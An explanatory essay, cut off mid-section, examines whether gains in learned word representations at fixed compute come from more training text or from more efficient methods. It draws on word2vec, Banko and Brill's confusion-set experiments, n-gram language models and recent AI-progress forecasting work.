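# More data or more efficient training: what improves learned representations at fixed compute, from word2vec onward

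## The question and the terms needed to follow it

A program that handles language has to turn words into numbers. The crudest way is to give every word in the vocabulary an index, but if "cat" is number 4,017 and "kitten" is number 22,950, nothing connects the two. Instead, researchers can train a model on a large body of text to produce a list of numbers for each word, with similar lists for words that occur in similar surroundings. Researchers had computed such lists for decades when *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) presented two unusually simple models for producing them, which soon became known as word2vec.

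Mikolov and colleagues at Google deliberately kept their models simple. They granted that these models might represent the data less precisely than a full neural network, but the models needed so little computation that they could train on far more text. They could process 1.6 billion words in less than a day, while earlier networks, by the authors' account, had never been trained on more than a few hundred million. The resulting word vectors beat those of the earlier networks on the paper's main test. The approach drew on an observation about the older n-gram model, which predicts the next word by counting how often short sequences of words occur. In that field, "simple models trained on huge amounts of data" did better than complex systems trained on less. But the authors also wrote that n-grams had reached their limits in many tasks, and that complex models typically beat them when both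 could train on large data sets.

The dispute concerns fixed compute, meaning a comparison in which every candidate may use the same amount of arithmetic for training. Suppose two teams work under the same limit. One trains an elaborate network on 300 million words, while the other trains a simple model on 6 billion and ends up with better word lists. The improvement could come from the extra text or from the method that made it possible to train on that much text. If the elaborate network would have done just as well on 6 billion words, the extra text explains the gap. But that network could not have processed 6 billion words within the limit, so in practice the choice of method made the difference. If the simple model would also have won on the same 300 million words, the extra text explains only part of the gap.

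### Representations and how to test them

A learned representation is a list of numbers that a model computes for a word, a text, an image or a protein, and that people can reuse for other tasks. A word vector is the learned representation of a single word. Its dimensionality is the count of numbers in the list, which ranged from 50 to 1,000 in the word2vec experiments.

A vector can be thought of as the coordinates of a point. In a toy example with two coordinates, the first for royalty and the second for maleness, king might be at (9, 8), man at (1, 8), woman at (1, 2) and queen at (9, 2). Subtracting man from king and adding woman gives (9, 2), which is queen. Real vectors have hundreds of unlabelled coordinates, yet the same arithmetic often works. Mikolov and colleagues built their main test, the analogy test, on this arithmetic. To answer "big is to biggest as small is to what?", they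 computed the vector for "biggest" minus "big" plus "small" and looked for the word whose vector pointed most nearly in the same direction, leaving out the words in the question. Only the exact expected word counted, so a synonym scored zero. The test had 19,544 questions, some about facts (Athens is to Greece as Oslo is to Norway) and the rest about grammar (great is to greater as tough is to tougher).

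Most people want word vectors that improve translation, search or question answering, rather than vectors that solve analogies. These are downstream tasks, meaning tasks other than the training objective on which researchers test a representation. Strictly, the analogy test is a downstream task too, since word2vec trains by predicting words from their neighbours and is not trained on analogy questions. "Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space", the word2vec paper, suggests that a high analogy score should go along with usefulness on other tasks. That is reasonable but not guaranteed. In the same paper, the model that led on analogies did worse than older networks at choosing the missing word in a sentence. "Better representations" therefore always means better at some task, and two people can disagree about what improved a representation because they have different tasks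 in mind.

### Tokens, parameters, loss and compute

A token is a word or a piece of a word, and researchers measure training text in tokens. Word2vec used whole words, while current language models mostly split rarer words into pieces. A parameter is a number inside a model that training adjusts, and a model's size is its number of parameters. A word2vec model with a vocabulary of one million words and 300 numbers per word has 300 million parameters in its word vectors alone. An epoch is one full pass over the training data.

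Hyperparameters are the settings that people choose before training starts, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each adjustment moves the parameters, and the context window, the number of neighbouring words the model uses. Choosing them carefully can improve a result without any new text or new idea, so comparing a carefully tuned method with a neglected one is a poor test of which method is better.

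Validation loss is the prediction error on held-out data, which is text of the same kind as the training data but not used in training. A lower loss is better. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and its loss at that position is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. The validation loss is the average over the held-out text. The loss is 1 bit if the model gave the right token a probability of one half, and 2 bits if it gave a probability of one quarter. Some writers prefer perplexity, which undoes the logarithm. A loss of 2 bits is a perplexity of 4, about the same uncertainty as a random choice among four equally likely tokens.

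Perplexity is getting attention again as a measure. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed it as a common yardstick for AI developers and published OpenAI's figures. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a trend to those figures for the evaluation group METR. They found that the logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. Better text, better methods and bigger budgets all lower perplexity, so the trend alone does not show how much each contributed to the faster decline.

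Loss also has limits as a measure. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) calls it an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, but notes that it doesn't account for the reinforcement learning that follows. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) adds that scores depend on the tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. Dividing the loss by bytes of text instead of tokens corrects for this.

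Models are harder to compare when they trained on different text. A model trained on forum posts will predict forum posts well, whatever else it has learned, so a fixed held-out set favours models whose training text resembles it. Patel and Han (2026) varied the training text on purpose in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, so they scored their models on ten benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions, instead of using loss. Downstream tasks are more or less the only way to test whether better data helps.

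That leaves training compute, the number of arithmetic operations spent on training a model, which researchers count in FLOPs (floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication). For the language models of today a common approximation is

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens processed, repeats included. The six comes from roughly two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four more to work out how to correct it. Say the budget is 6 × 10^18 FLOPs. Then N times D can be at most 10^18. A model with 100 million parameters can process 10 billion tokens. A model with 1 billion parameters can process only 1 billion tokens, and one with 10 billion parameters gets 100 million, which is very little text for so large a model. Every increase in size comes out of the text, and the reverse.

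Word2vec follows a similar rule. Mikolov and colleagues calculated the computation needed for training as the number of epochs times the number of words in the training text times the computation per word. In their simpler model, the computation per word is proportional to the length of the vectors, so doubling the text takes about as much computation as doubling the vector length. The total number of parameters affects computation much less than in a current language model, because each training step uses the vectors of only a few words.

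### What "more data" and "efficiency" run together

Suppose the budget stays at 6 × 10^18 FLOPs and the model at 100 million parameters, and the team has 2 billion tokens of text. The budget is enough to process 10 billion tokens, so the team trains on its text five times. It could get better results from the same compute in four different ways, which people tend to mix up when they talk about "more data" or "a more efficient method".

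The team could find 8 billion more tokens and make a single pass over all 10 billion, using the same amount of compute. This increases the data scale, the number of distinct tokens the model sees. The argument for this option is that fresh text is what improves a model, and everything else helps only by freeing compute for more of it. The word2vec results offer some support, since one pass over twice as much text matched or slightly beat three passes over the original, with a third less computation.

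A developer could replace poor text with good text without changing the amount. Data quality is how much a token helps on the tasks used to judge the model, so it depends on the choice of tasks. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that much of the progress people credit to clever methods comes from better data. His best example is Qwen3, a Chinese language model that in his description shares nearly all of its architecture and training setup with Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better. He writes from experience in the field and offers no measurements. Idahl, in *Open LLM Projects Should Allocate More Compute for Data Than Training*, argues that reported gains of six to nine times from filtering, curating and generating text would justify putting at least 80% of an open project's development compute into data.

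The team could instead change the method, meaning the architecture, the training objective, the optimizer (the rule that turns errors into parameter adjustments) or the hyperparameters. Such changes aim to improve training efficiency, which is how good a result a method gets from a given amount of compute on given data. If a new method needs 3 × 10^18 FLOPs to reach a loss that used to take 6 × 10^18, its compute multiplier is two. Those who favour this approach expect most of the improvement to come from new ideas. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports a recipe that matches the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading open-weight model, with about 50 times fewer FLOPs. That ratio compares whole recipes, including their training text, so it shows how far a small company can get on a small budget but not how much of the gain comes from the method.

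Finally, the team could keep the same text and method but change the size of the model. For any compute budget, the split between model size and training tokens that gives the lowest loss is called compute-optimal, and a team far from it is wasting compute. On this view, many past gains came from correcting models that were too large or too small for their budget. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a 2025 study of language-model training, lists such a rebalancing as one of the two largest gains it counts. Once the split is right, rebalancing brings no further gain until the method or the budget changes.

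Word2vec changed all of these factors at once. Its designers removed the most expensive layer of the network, moved to a news collection of about 6 billion words, and lengthened the vectors well beyond the 50 to 100 numbers that were then usual. Later progress is also hard to attribute. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* lists among its limitations that better algorithms and larger budgets arrived together, which makes their contributions hard to separate after the fact. Experiments can separate such factors. Millidge suggested training an old recipe and a new one, each on old text and on new text, with equal compute, and seeing where the gains appear. Patel and Han ran essentially that experiment a year later and credited data with the larger share of the gains.

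### Why forecasters want the answer

AI forecasters often split progress into growth in compute and "software progress". Anson Ho of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, defines software progress in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) as a fall in the training compute needed to reach the same capability, through better algorithms or better data. He estimates that the compute needed falls severalfold each year, with very wide error bars. His definition deliberately combines data and algorithms, but forecasters need to separate them because gains from each would run out for different reasons.

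If the gains come from distinct text, progress depends on the supply of text. Patel and Han note that nobody is producing another internet and that there is a limit to how much curation can improve a fixed collection. If text written by models proved a poor substitute, the main driver of pretraining would stall, though they add that they have no active reason to expect this. If the gains come from quality, the scarce input may be skilled labour. Millidge points to data-labelling companies with revenues of around a billion dollars each, and sees the need for so much expert-made material as a mild reason to expect human-level AI later than he otherwise would.

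If the gains come from ideas, their pace depends on research, and AI systems may soon do much of that research. Ho discusses the possibility of a "software intelligence explosion", in which automated researchers improve the software they run on and each improvement speeds up the next. This could also happen if the gains come from better data. Patel and Han relay a suggestion from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that automated researchers could improve training datasets too, by trying many versions and keeping what works.

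Hardware contributes to AI progress in two ways. First, Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train AI models has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, mostly because companies spent more. Second, some methods give large gains only in large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a technique that yields a 1.1-fold gain at 10^20 FLOPs and a 4-fold gain at 10^25. Where that pattern holds, a new technique helps little until enough compute is available, and Ho counts this as a reason to think a software intelligence explosion is less likely. Davidson agrees about the direction but thinks the effect is small. He argues that companies probably measure their algorithmic progress every few months, and that compute grows too little in that time to inflate the figure much. He asks them to publish data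 that would test this.

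## The case for a simple model trained on much more data

The claim that a simple method trained on plenty of text beats a clever one trained on little is older than word2vec. Its best-known experiment is in *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation* (2001), by Banko and Brill, two Microsoft researchers who had a fixed amount of time to improve a grammar checker. They considered modifying the standard learning algorithms, exploring new ones and designing more sophisticated features. All of these seemed to require a lot of work, so they first tried giving an existing method far more text.

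Their test task used confusion sets, groups of words that writers mix up, such as to/too/two or weather/whether. One of these words is blanked out of a sentence, and the program uses the surrounding words to choose which member of the set belongs there. Training examples need no hand labeling, because any well-edited text already contains the right answers. Even so, researchers had trained on less than a million words, and the learning curve (accuracy plotted against the amount of training text) seemed to flatten near that size.

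Banko and Brill collected a billion words of news, scientific abstracts, government transcripts and literature. They tested on a million words of the Wall Street Journal, which they had left out of the training text. In a companion paper, *Mitigating the Paucity-of-Data Problem*, they ran five standard learners with default settings and averaged the results over ten confusion sets. The worst learner with about 20 million words beat the best learner with one million. Accuracy rose by roughly the same amount with each tenfold increase in text and was still rising at a billion words.

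The simplest of the five learners is little more than a lookup table. It counts how often each member of the confusion set appears between a particular pair of neighbouring words. For a new sentence, it picks the member with the highest count for the two words around the gap. If it has no counts for that pair, it uses only the word before the gap, then only the word after, and finally picks the most common member of the set. Trained on 10 million words, it beat all the other learners trained on one million. Banko and Brill proposed that their field put more effort into building larger annotated collections and less into comparing learners on small ones.

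### Trillions of words for translation

Google applied the same idea to translation with about a thousand times as much text. In 2005 Franz Och, who worked on translation there, showed a chart headed "More data is better data". Saphra, Cho and colleagues (2023), in *First Tragedy, then Parse*, describe the chart as showing accuracy rising steadily with more text, up to a system trained on well over a trillion words. One of them was in the room and recalls researchers realising within a minute that years of their work no longer mattered. Each doubling of the text raised BLEU, an automatic score for how closely a translation matches human ones, by the same amount.

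Translation systems of that period could use so much text because only one of their two models needed example translations, which are scarce. That translation model estimated how well a candidate English sentence matched the foreign one. The other, a language model, estimated how plausible the candidate was as English, and it could be trained on any English text. Och and his colleagues published their method for the language model two years later in *Large Language Models in Machine Translation* (Brants, Popat and colleagues, 2007). They trained on up to 2 trillion tokens and obtained as many as 300 billion n-grams, which are sequences of n consecutive tokens.

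An n-gram model is little more than a table of counts. To judge how likely "mat" is after "on the", it divides the count of "on the mat" by the count of "on the". The trouble starts when "on the mat" never occurred in the training text, because the ratio is then zero. Careful methods, of which Kneser-Ney smoothing is the best known, move some probability from sequences that occurred to sequences that did not, and keep the total at one. Brants and colleagues used a cruder rule that they named Stupid Backoff. As they explain in a 2008 patent application, the rule drops the earliest word and multiplies the ratio for the shorter sequence by a penalty, which can be a constant:

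score(mat | on the) = penalty × count("the mat") / count("the")

The rule skips the computation that would make these scores add up to one. Brants and colleagues found that its quality approached that of Kneser-Ney smoothing as the amount of training text grew.

Other measurements also suggest that careful smoothing matters less with enough text. Chelba, Mikolov and colleagues (2013), in *One Billion Word Benchmark for Measuring Progress in Statistical Language Modeling*, trained many kinds of model on the same 0.8 billion words. At that size Stupid Backoff was still far behind Kneser-Ney, with a perplexity of 87.9 against 67.6. Katz smoothing, an older method, reached 79.9, so Kneser-Ney had a 15% advantage over it. Chelba (2017), in *Language Modeling in the Era of Abundant Data*, reported that on Google search queries this advantage was 8% at 10 billion words and 5% at 100 billion.

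Halevy, Norvig and Pereira, three Google researchers, generalised such results in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (2009), where they wrote that "simple models and a lot of data trump more elaborate models" that have less data. They compared the Brown Corpus, a clean, hand-annotated collection of one million words, with a trillion-word collection that Google had taken from unfiltered web pages. The web text was full of errors, but they thought its size outweighed them. They argued that much of web data consists of events that are individually rare but collectively common, and that a model that memorises these events needs no general rule to cover them. They added that counting is also practical because it takes time in proportion to the data and is easy to spread over many machines.

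Halevy and colleagues reported no new experiments, but they drew on an example from outside language. James Hays and Alexei Efros had written a program that fills holes in a photograph with pieces of other photographs. It did poorly with thousands of photographs to draw on and well with millions. From this, Halevy and colleagues inferred that many tasks have a threshold of sufficient data, perhaps around a billion examples, whereas Banko and Brill had found steady improvement with no sign of a threshold.

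In the same essay, Halevy and colleagues advised against learned representations. They thought that abstract representations with no counterpart in language, such as clusters of words, are hard to learn and tend to lose information, and they preferred to count the words themselves. The numbers in a word vector are abstract in this sense, so word2vec follows the essay's argument for more data but uses the kind of representation they had advised against.

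Mikolov and colleagues, who took the principle from n-gram models, also gave examples of tasks where it stops working. In speech recognition, high-quality transcribed speech in the relevant domain often amounts to only millions of words. In translation, existing collections for many languages hold a few billion words or less. They wrote that in such cases scaling up the basic techniques will bring no significant progress, and researchers need more advanced ones.

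### The argument as premises

Written out, the data-first argument for spending a budget on text rests on four premises:

1. More text keeps improving results well beyond the amounts that researchers normally use.
2. The improvement from extra text is larger than the difference between a simple method and an elaborate one.
3. The extra text exists, resembles the task and costs little to collect and label.
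4. A simple method can process much more text with the same compute.

The evidence for steady gains from more text is strong, but Banko and Brill also found a limit to them. They examined a sample of the errors that winnow, one of their learners, still made after a billion words of training. In 57% of them, the sentence contained an informative word that had never appeared in the training text, so more text could help. In another 42%, the nearby words did not settle the choice. In "It's like you're king of the hill", for example, a few neighbouring words give little basis for choosing "you're" over "your". More text of the same kind would not fix these errors, which require a different method that uses more of the sentence. The remaining 1% were mistakes in the newspaper.

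More training text can make a model worse. *Query Language Modeling for Voice Search* (Chelba, Schalkwyk and colleagues, 2010) built a model for spoken Google searches from the most recent 230 billion words of typed queries. Training on a much larger set that also included older queries gave a perplexity of 132 on new queries, worse than the 121 from the smaller set, though the vocabularies differed, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. The team suspected that queries change over time and that a model built on three-word sequences was too small to absorb the additional text. In their experience, more data "needs to be matched with increased demand on the modeling side". Making the model about a hundred times larger, while keeping the 230 billion words, reduced the speech recogniser's word errors by 10%.

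Whether extra text matters more than the choice of method depends on which methods are compared. The differences between Banko and Brill's learners were smaller than the gain from a twentyfold increase in text. In translation, researchers spent years adding grammatical structure to their systems, but Saphra and colleagues report that none of it lasted. Google's statistical system still relied on a table of phrases when it was retired. In language modelling, better methods brought large gains. In *A Bit of Progress in Language Modeling*, a Microsoft Research report from the same year as Banko and Brill's papers, Goodman combined the known improvements to simple n-gram models and cut perplexity by 38% to 50% on the same text. Schwenk and Koehn (2008) began *Large and Diverse Language Models for Statistical Machine Translation* by remarking that more data is often better data. They then gained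 more than 2 BLEU points over a strong translation system by adding continuous-space models, which are neural networks that represent words as vectors. Neural networks later replaced statistical translation.

The learning curves also crossed. The lookup table was among the best learners at one million words and the worst at a billion, while the learner that came last at a million improved a great deal. Banko and Brill concluded that rankings on small collections are poor predictors of which method will do best on large ones. This is a good reason to collect more text, but it counts against choosing the simplest method, which did worst when every method had a billion words.

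Chelba's search-query results cross in the opposite direction. The table gives perplexity, with parameter counts in brackets. A recurrent network is a neural network that carries a memory from one word to the next.

| Model | 10 billion words | 100 billion words |
|---|---|---|
| Kneser-Ney 6-gram | 114.5 (4.1 billion) | 87.9 (24.5 billion) |
| Recurrent network | 111.1 (4.1 billion) | 101.0 (4.1 billion) |

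The network did better at 10 billion words, when the two models were the same size. At 100 billion words the n-gram model did better, but by then it had six times as many parameters, because a table of counts gets a new entry for every new sequence. The network had stayed the same size. Chelba concluded that complex models need to scale up gracefully. Because only one model grew, the reversal is weak evidence about either method.

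The argument depends on the task mainly because some tasks have more suitable text than others. Banko and Brill recognised that confusion sets were a favourable case in needing no hand labelling. They estimated that checking part-of-speech labels by hand for a billion words would take 1.5 million hours and cost about $15 million. They also trained ten classifiers on a million words, used them to label the rest of the text, and kept only the examples on which all ten agreed. For then/than, accuracy rose from 96.2% to 97.2% as the text grew to 100 million words, then fell to 95.9% at 500 million. With correct labels on the full billion words, it reached 98.8%.

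This problem doesn't arise for word vectors, which can be trained on ordinary text without added labels, but the text still has to resemble the task. In the voice-search study, a model trained on American queries had a perplexity of 234 on British ones, while a model trained on about a quarter as much text from British queries scored 110. Removing duplicates also reduces the supply of text. The One Billion Word Benchmark shrank from 2.9 billion words to 0.8 billion when duplicate sentences were removed. Web text is more plentiful. In Buck (2014), an n-gram model built on 975 billion tokens of deduplicated web text raised translation scores by 0.5 to 1.4 BLEU points.

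None of the experiments behind the data-first view held compute fixed. Banko and Brill held their own working time fixed and let the computation grow. The learner with 20 million words trained on twenty times as much text as its rival, and they did not report how much computation that took. One of the five learners could not run on more than 100 million words, the kind of limit a fixed budget would impose on a compute-heavy method. Their models also grew with the text, which they noted could be a problem when memory is limited. The premise that simple methods process more text for the same compute is plausible for counting, but these studies did not test it.

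### What the view predicts at fixed compute

If all four premises hold, a team with limited compute should choose the method that needs the least compute per word and use the savings to train on more text. The simple method should then learn better representations at equal compute, even if it learns worse ones from equal text. By the same reasoning, a smaller model trained on more text should beat a larger one trained on less, as DeepMind's Chinchilla did in 2022.

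This prediction has a limit because learning curves can cross. Suppose the simple method scores 80% with a million words and gains 3 points with each tenfold increase in text. The elaborate method scores 79% with the same million words and gains 5 points per tenfold increase, but it needs ten times as much compute per word. In each row of this invented example, both methods have the same compute budget.

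| Budget | Simple method | Elaborate method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 83% (10 million words) | 79% (1 million words) |
| 10 units | 86% (100 million words) | 84% (10 million words) |
| 100 units | 89% (1 billion words) | 89% (100 million words) |
| 1,000 units | 92% (10 billion words) | 94% (1 billion words) |

The simple method needs less compute, which gives it a fixed advantage, worth 3 points here. The elaborate method closes the gap by 2 points with every tenfold increase in the compute budget, so it will eventually overtake the simple one if the slopes of the curves stay the same. Under these assumptions, the data-first view is right only up to a certain budget, which depends on the ratio of the two methods' compute requirements.

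The One Billion Word Benchmark reports training times, which allow a rough check with real models. The Kneser-Ney n-gram model took 3 hours on 100 processors, or 300 processor-hours. The largest recurrent network, combined with a simpler model, took 240 hours on 24 processors, or 5,760 processor-hours. The network reached a perplexity of 51.3, against 67.6 for the n-gram model, with about 19 times the computation. If training time grows in proportion to text, the n-gram model could have processed some 16 billion words with the same computation as the network. On Google's search queries, ten times more text lowered an n-gram model's perplexity by 23%. At that rate, 16 billion words would lower the benchmark model's perplexity to about 48, slightly better than the network's.

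That estimate is crude because it applies a rate measured on search queries to another kind of text, and because training times depend on the implementation, according to the benchmark paper. Still, it suggests that in 2013 the n-gram model and the neural network performed about equally well at equal compute, provided that 16 billion words of suitable text existed. With less text, the n-gram model could not have used all the compute it saved, and the network would have performed better.

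## What the word2vec experiments measured

Like the earlier studies, the word2vec paper did not hold compute fixed, but Mikolov and colleagues published enough settings and training times for others to make a fixed-compute comparison. They trained a neural network and their two simpler models on the same text and scored them all on the same analogy questions. They also varied the amount of text and the length of the vectors separately.

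### Where a neural network spends its compute

Word2vec was meant to simplify the feedforward neural language model, which predicts the next word from a fixed number of preceding words. In one experiment, the model uses eight preceding words and represents each as a vector of 640 numbers. It joins the eight vectors into a list of 5,120 numbers and passes the list to a hidden layer of 640 units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the list, using its own weights, and applies a non-linear function to the result, which lets the model respond to combinations of words. From the 640 results, the model computes a score for every word in the vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. Training adjusts the weights and word vectors to make the actual next word more probable, so the vectors are a by-product of learning to predict.

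In symbols, the word2vec paper's rule for training cost is

O = E × T × Q

where E is the number of epochs, T the number of words in the training text and Q the computation per word, which Mikolov and colleagues measured as the number of parameters the model has to access. For the feedforward network,

Q = N × D + N × D × H + H × V

where N is the number of preceding words, D the dimensionality of the word vectors, H the number of hidden units and V the size of the vocabulary. The vocabulary in this experiment had about 82,000 words. Looking up the vectors (N × D) therefore costs 5,120, the hidden layer (N × D × H) 3.3 million and the output (H × V) 52 million.

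The output takes so much computation because the model has to process the entire vocabulary at every step. *word2vec Parameter Learning Explained* (Rong, 2014) describes how each word has two vectors, an input vector for when it serves as context and an output vector for when it is the word to predict. Learning the input vectors takes little computation, since each step changes only those of the context words. To get a probability, however, the model must compare the context with the output vector of every word. It then has to correct all of those output vectors, pulling the right word's vector towards the context and pushing the others away.

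Hierarchical softmax avoids most of this work. It places the words at the leaves of a binary tree, so that one choice among 82,000 words becomes about 16 choices between left and right. The probability of a word is the product of the probabilities of the turns on the path to it. The output term falls from H × V to about H × log2(V), or roughly 10,000. Mikolov and colleagues used a tree that gives frequent words shorter paths, which roughly doubles the speed of the output step again for a vocabulary of a million words.

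Once the output layer needs this little computation, the hidden layer accounts for more than 99% of the computation that remains, and both new word2vec models omit it.

CBOW (continuous bag of words) averages the vectors of the four words before a gap and the four words after it, and predicts the missing word directly from the average. Averaging discards word order, so CBOW computes the same average when predicting "bit" in "the dog bit the man" as in "the man bit the dog".

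Skip-gram does the reverse of CBOW, using the middle word to predict each of its neighbours separately. For every word in the text, it draws a random distance between 1 and a maximum C, which was 10 in these experiments, and predicts all the words within that distance on both sides. Close neighbours are therefore predicted more often than distant ones. Skip-gram makes 11 predictions per word on average, so it takes more computation than CBOW.

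The table applies the paper's formulas to this experiment's settings, assuming all the models use the tree. The recurrent network stores its memory in a hidden layer that feeds back into itself.

| Model | Q | Q in this experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Feedforward network | N × D + N × D × H + H × log2(V) | 3,290,000 |
| Recurrent network | H × H + H × log2(V) | 420,000 |
| Skip-gram | C × (D + D × log2(V)) | 111,000 |
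| CBOW | N × D + D × log2(V) | 15,600 |

Based on parameter counts, CBOW needs about 1/200 of the feedforward network's compute per word, and skip-gram about 1/30. Measured training times differ by less, because parameter counts leave out the time spent moving data and coordinating machines.

### Negative sampling and subsampling

Later that year, *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues, 2013) introduced two changes that further reduced the compute needed to train skip-gram.

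Negative sampling gives up on probabilities over the vocabulary. Suppose that "Paris" occurs near "France" in the text. The model takes that true pair, draws k random words from the vocabulary, and learns to tell the true neighbour from the random ones. For each pair it maximises

log σ(u_Paris · v_France) + the sum, over the k random words w, of log σ(−u_w · v_France)

In this formula, v is a word's input vector and u its output vector. The dot product multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) converts that sum to a value between 0 and 1. The objective is high when the true pair has a large dot product and the random pairs have small ones. With k = 5, each prediction involves six output vectors instead of the whole vocabulary. Mikolov and colleagues recommended 5 to 20 random words for small collections of text and 2 to 5 for large ones.

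The model no longer produces usable probabilities, so perplexity can't be used to evaluate it. This was acceptable because the goal was only to learn good vectors.

Subsampling deletes many occurrences of very common words before training. "France" near "Paris" is informative, while "France" near "the" is not, since nearly every word appears near "the". The chance of deleting an occurrence of a word is

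1 − √(t / f)

where f is the word's share of the text and t is a threshold of about one in 100,000. A word that makes up 1% of the text loses about 97% of its occurrences. A word that makes up one in 10,000 loses 68%, and words rarer than the threshold lose none.

Mikolov and colleagues tested both changes on one billion words of news text, using 300-dimensional vectors. The table gives the analogy score and the training time.

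| Method | All words | With subsampling |
|---|---|---|
| Tree (hierarchical softmax) | 47% in 41 minutes | 55% in 21 minutes |
| Negative sampling, k = 5 | 59% in 38 minutes | 60% in 14 minutes |
| Negative sampling, k = 15 | 61% in 97 minutes | 61% in 36 minutes |

Switching from hierarchical softmax on the full text to negative sampling with five random words on the subsampled text raised accuracy by 13 points and cut training time by two thirds. The corpus and vector length stayed the same, so the gain came from more efficient training. Subsampling also goes against a simple reading of "more data is better". It discarded much of the running text, and the vectors were as good or better, so the deleted tokens had used compute while teaching the model almost nothing.

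The second 2013 paper also contains the most direct test of text volume in the word2vec work. It used analogies about phrases, such as "Montreal is to Montreal Canadiens as Toronto is to Toronto Maple Leafs", and treated each phrase as a single token. A model with vectors of 1,000 numbers scored 72% after training on 33 billion words and 66% on 6 billion. Mikolov and colleagues took this as a sign that a large amount of text is crucial, but 5.5 times the text also takes about 5.5 times the compute, so the comparison doesn't hold compute fixed. On one billion words of the same news data, subsampling, which thins out frequent words, raised the tree-based model's phrase score from 19% to 47% while saving compute. The tree-based model did worst of the methods on single-word analogies but best on phrases with subsampling.

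### Longer vectors or more text

The most useful data for a fixed-compute comparison are in the first paper. Mikolov and colleagues trained CBOW with each of four vector lengths on each of six amounts of text, and scored the 24 models on the analogy questions that use only the 30,000 most frequent words. They concluded that, past some point, increasing only the vector length or only the amount of text helped less and less, so both had to grow together. They remarked that other researchers were training on fairly large amounts of text with vectors that were too short.

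The grid can also be used to compare models trained with equal computation. CBOW's computation per word is D × (N + log2(V)), where D is the vector length, N the context size and V the vocabulary size. N and V are fixed throughout the grid, so total computation is proportional to the number of training words times the vector length. Training vectors of 600 numbers on 24 million words therefore takes about the same computation as training vectors of 300 numbers on 49 million. "Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space" notes this trade-off but does not compare the scores of models trained with equal computation.

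In each row below, the 600- and 300-dimensional models take the same compute to train as each other, and so do the 100- and 50-dimensional models. In each pair, T is the amount of text used to train the longer vectors, and the shorter vectors get twice as much.

| T (words) | 600 numbers, T | 300 numbers, 2T | 100 numbers, T | 50 numbers, 2T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 million | 24.0% | 29.2% | 19.4% | 15.7% |
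| 49 million | 30.1% | 35.3% | 23.1% | 18.6% |
| 98 million | 36.5% | 38.6% | 27.8% | 19.1% |
| 196 million | 40.8% | 43.7% | 28.7% | 22.5% |
| 391 million | 46.6% | 45.9% | 33.4% | 23.2% |

Vectors of 300 numbers trained on more text score higher than vectors of 600 numbers at the four smaller compute budgets, by 5.2, 5.2, 2.1 and 2.9 points, but score 0.7 points lower at the largest. Vectors of 100 numbers score higher than vectors of 50 numbers trained on more text at every budget, by 3.7 points at the smallest and 10.2 at the largest. Doubling the text barely helps vectors of 50 numbers because they are so short.

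Whether vectors of 100 or 300 numbers scored higher probably depended on the compute budget. Vectors of 300 numbers trained on 24 million words scored 23.2%. The same compute could train vectors of 100 numbers on 72 million words. The grid has no such model, but vectors of 100 numbers scored 23.1% on 49 million words and 27.8% on 98 million, so they were probably ahead. At twice the budget, the longer vectors scored 29.2%, slightly above the estimated 27.8% to 28.7% for the shorter ones.

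The best of the four vector lengths was probably 100 numbers at the smallest compute budget that allows a comparison and 300 over most of the range. At the largest budget, 600 was slightly better. In this grid, whether it is better to use more compute on text or on vector length depends on the budget and on how long the vectors already are. Researchers later found the same pattern in much larger language models.

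These scores come from single runs, which matters most for the narrow result at the largest budget. Rettenmeier (2020), in *Word Embeddings*, trained skip-gram 128 times on the same Wikipedia text, shuffling the documents each time. The standard deviation of the analogy scores was 0.2 points for English, with 4.5 billion tokens, and 0.5 for Czech, with 225 million. At the Czech level of noise, chance would typically produce a gap of about 0.7 points between two single runs. The grid also has an unexpected drop: with vectors of 100 numbers, the score fell from 33.4% to 32.2% when the text doubled from 391 to 783 million words. Chance could therefore explain the crossover at the largest budget, but not gaps of five points. The general trend is more reliable than the exact crossing point, since the advantage of the shorter vectors shrinks from 5.2 points to nothing as the budget increases sixteenfold.

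Ignoring compute, longer vectors did better at every amount of text in the grid, though going from 300 to 600 dimensions added only 0.8 points at 24 million words and 4.5 points at 783 million. *Understand Functionality and Dimensionality of Vector Embeddings* (2018) explains why longer vectors help more when there is more text. Vectors that are too short lose information about how words are used, while vectors that are too long also record chance patterns in the particular text. A larger collection has fewer chance patterns relative to its real ones, so the best length rises. The paper recommends 100 to 200 dimensions for collections of 10 to 100 million tokens and 200 to 400 for collections of 1 to 10 billion.

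A wide range of vector lengths is also close to optimal. For a Wikipedia collection of more than two billion tokens, the predicted best length for word2vec was 391, but any length from 211 to 658 came within 5% of the optimum on the theory's own measure of error. On a small collection, word2vec vectors with as many as 10,000 numbers kept 80% to 90% of the best score. Vectors that are too long mainly waste compute, which at a fixed budget could have been used to train on more text. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason for the diminishing returns on the analogy test. The structure that makes analogies work is already present in the few most important dimensions, and it gets stronger as dimensions are added and then saturates.

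### New text, repeated text or longer vectors

Mikolov and colleagues also started from one pass over 783 million words with 300 numbers per vector, then used extra compute in three ways. These scores are lower than those in the grid because they cover all the analogy questions, including those with rare words.

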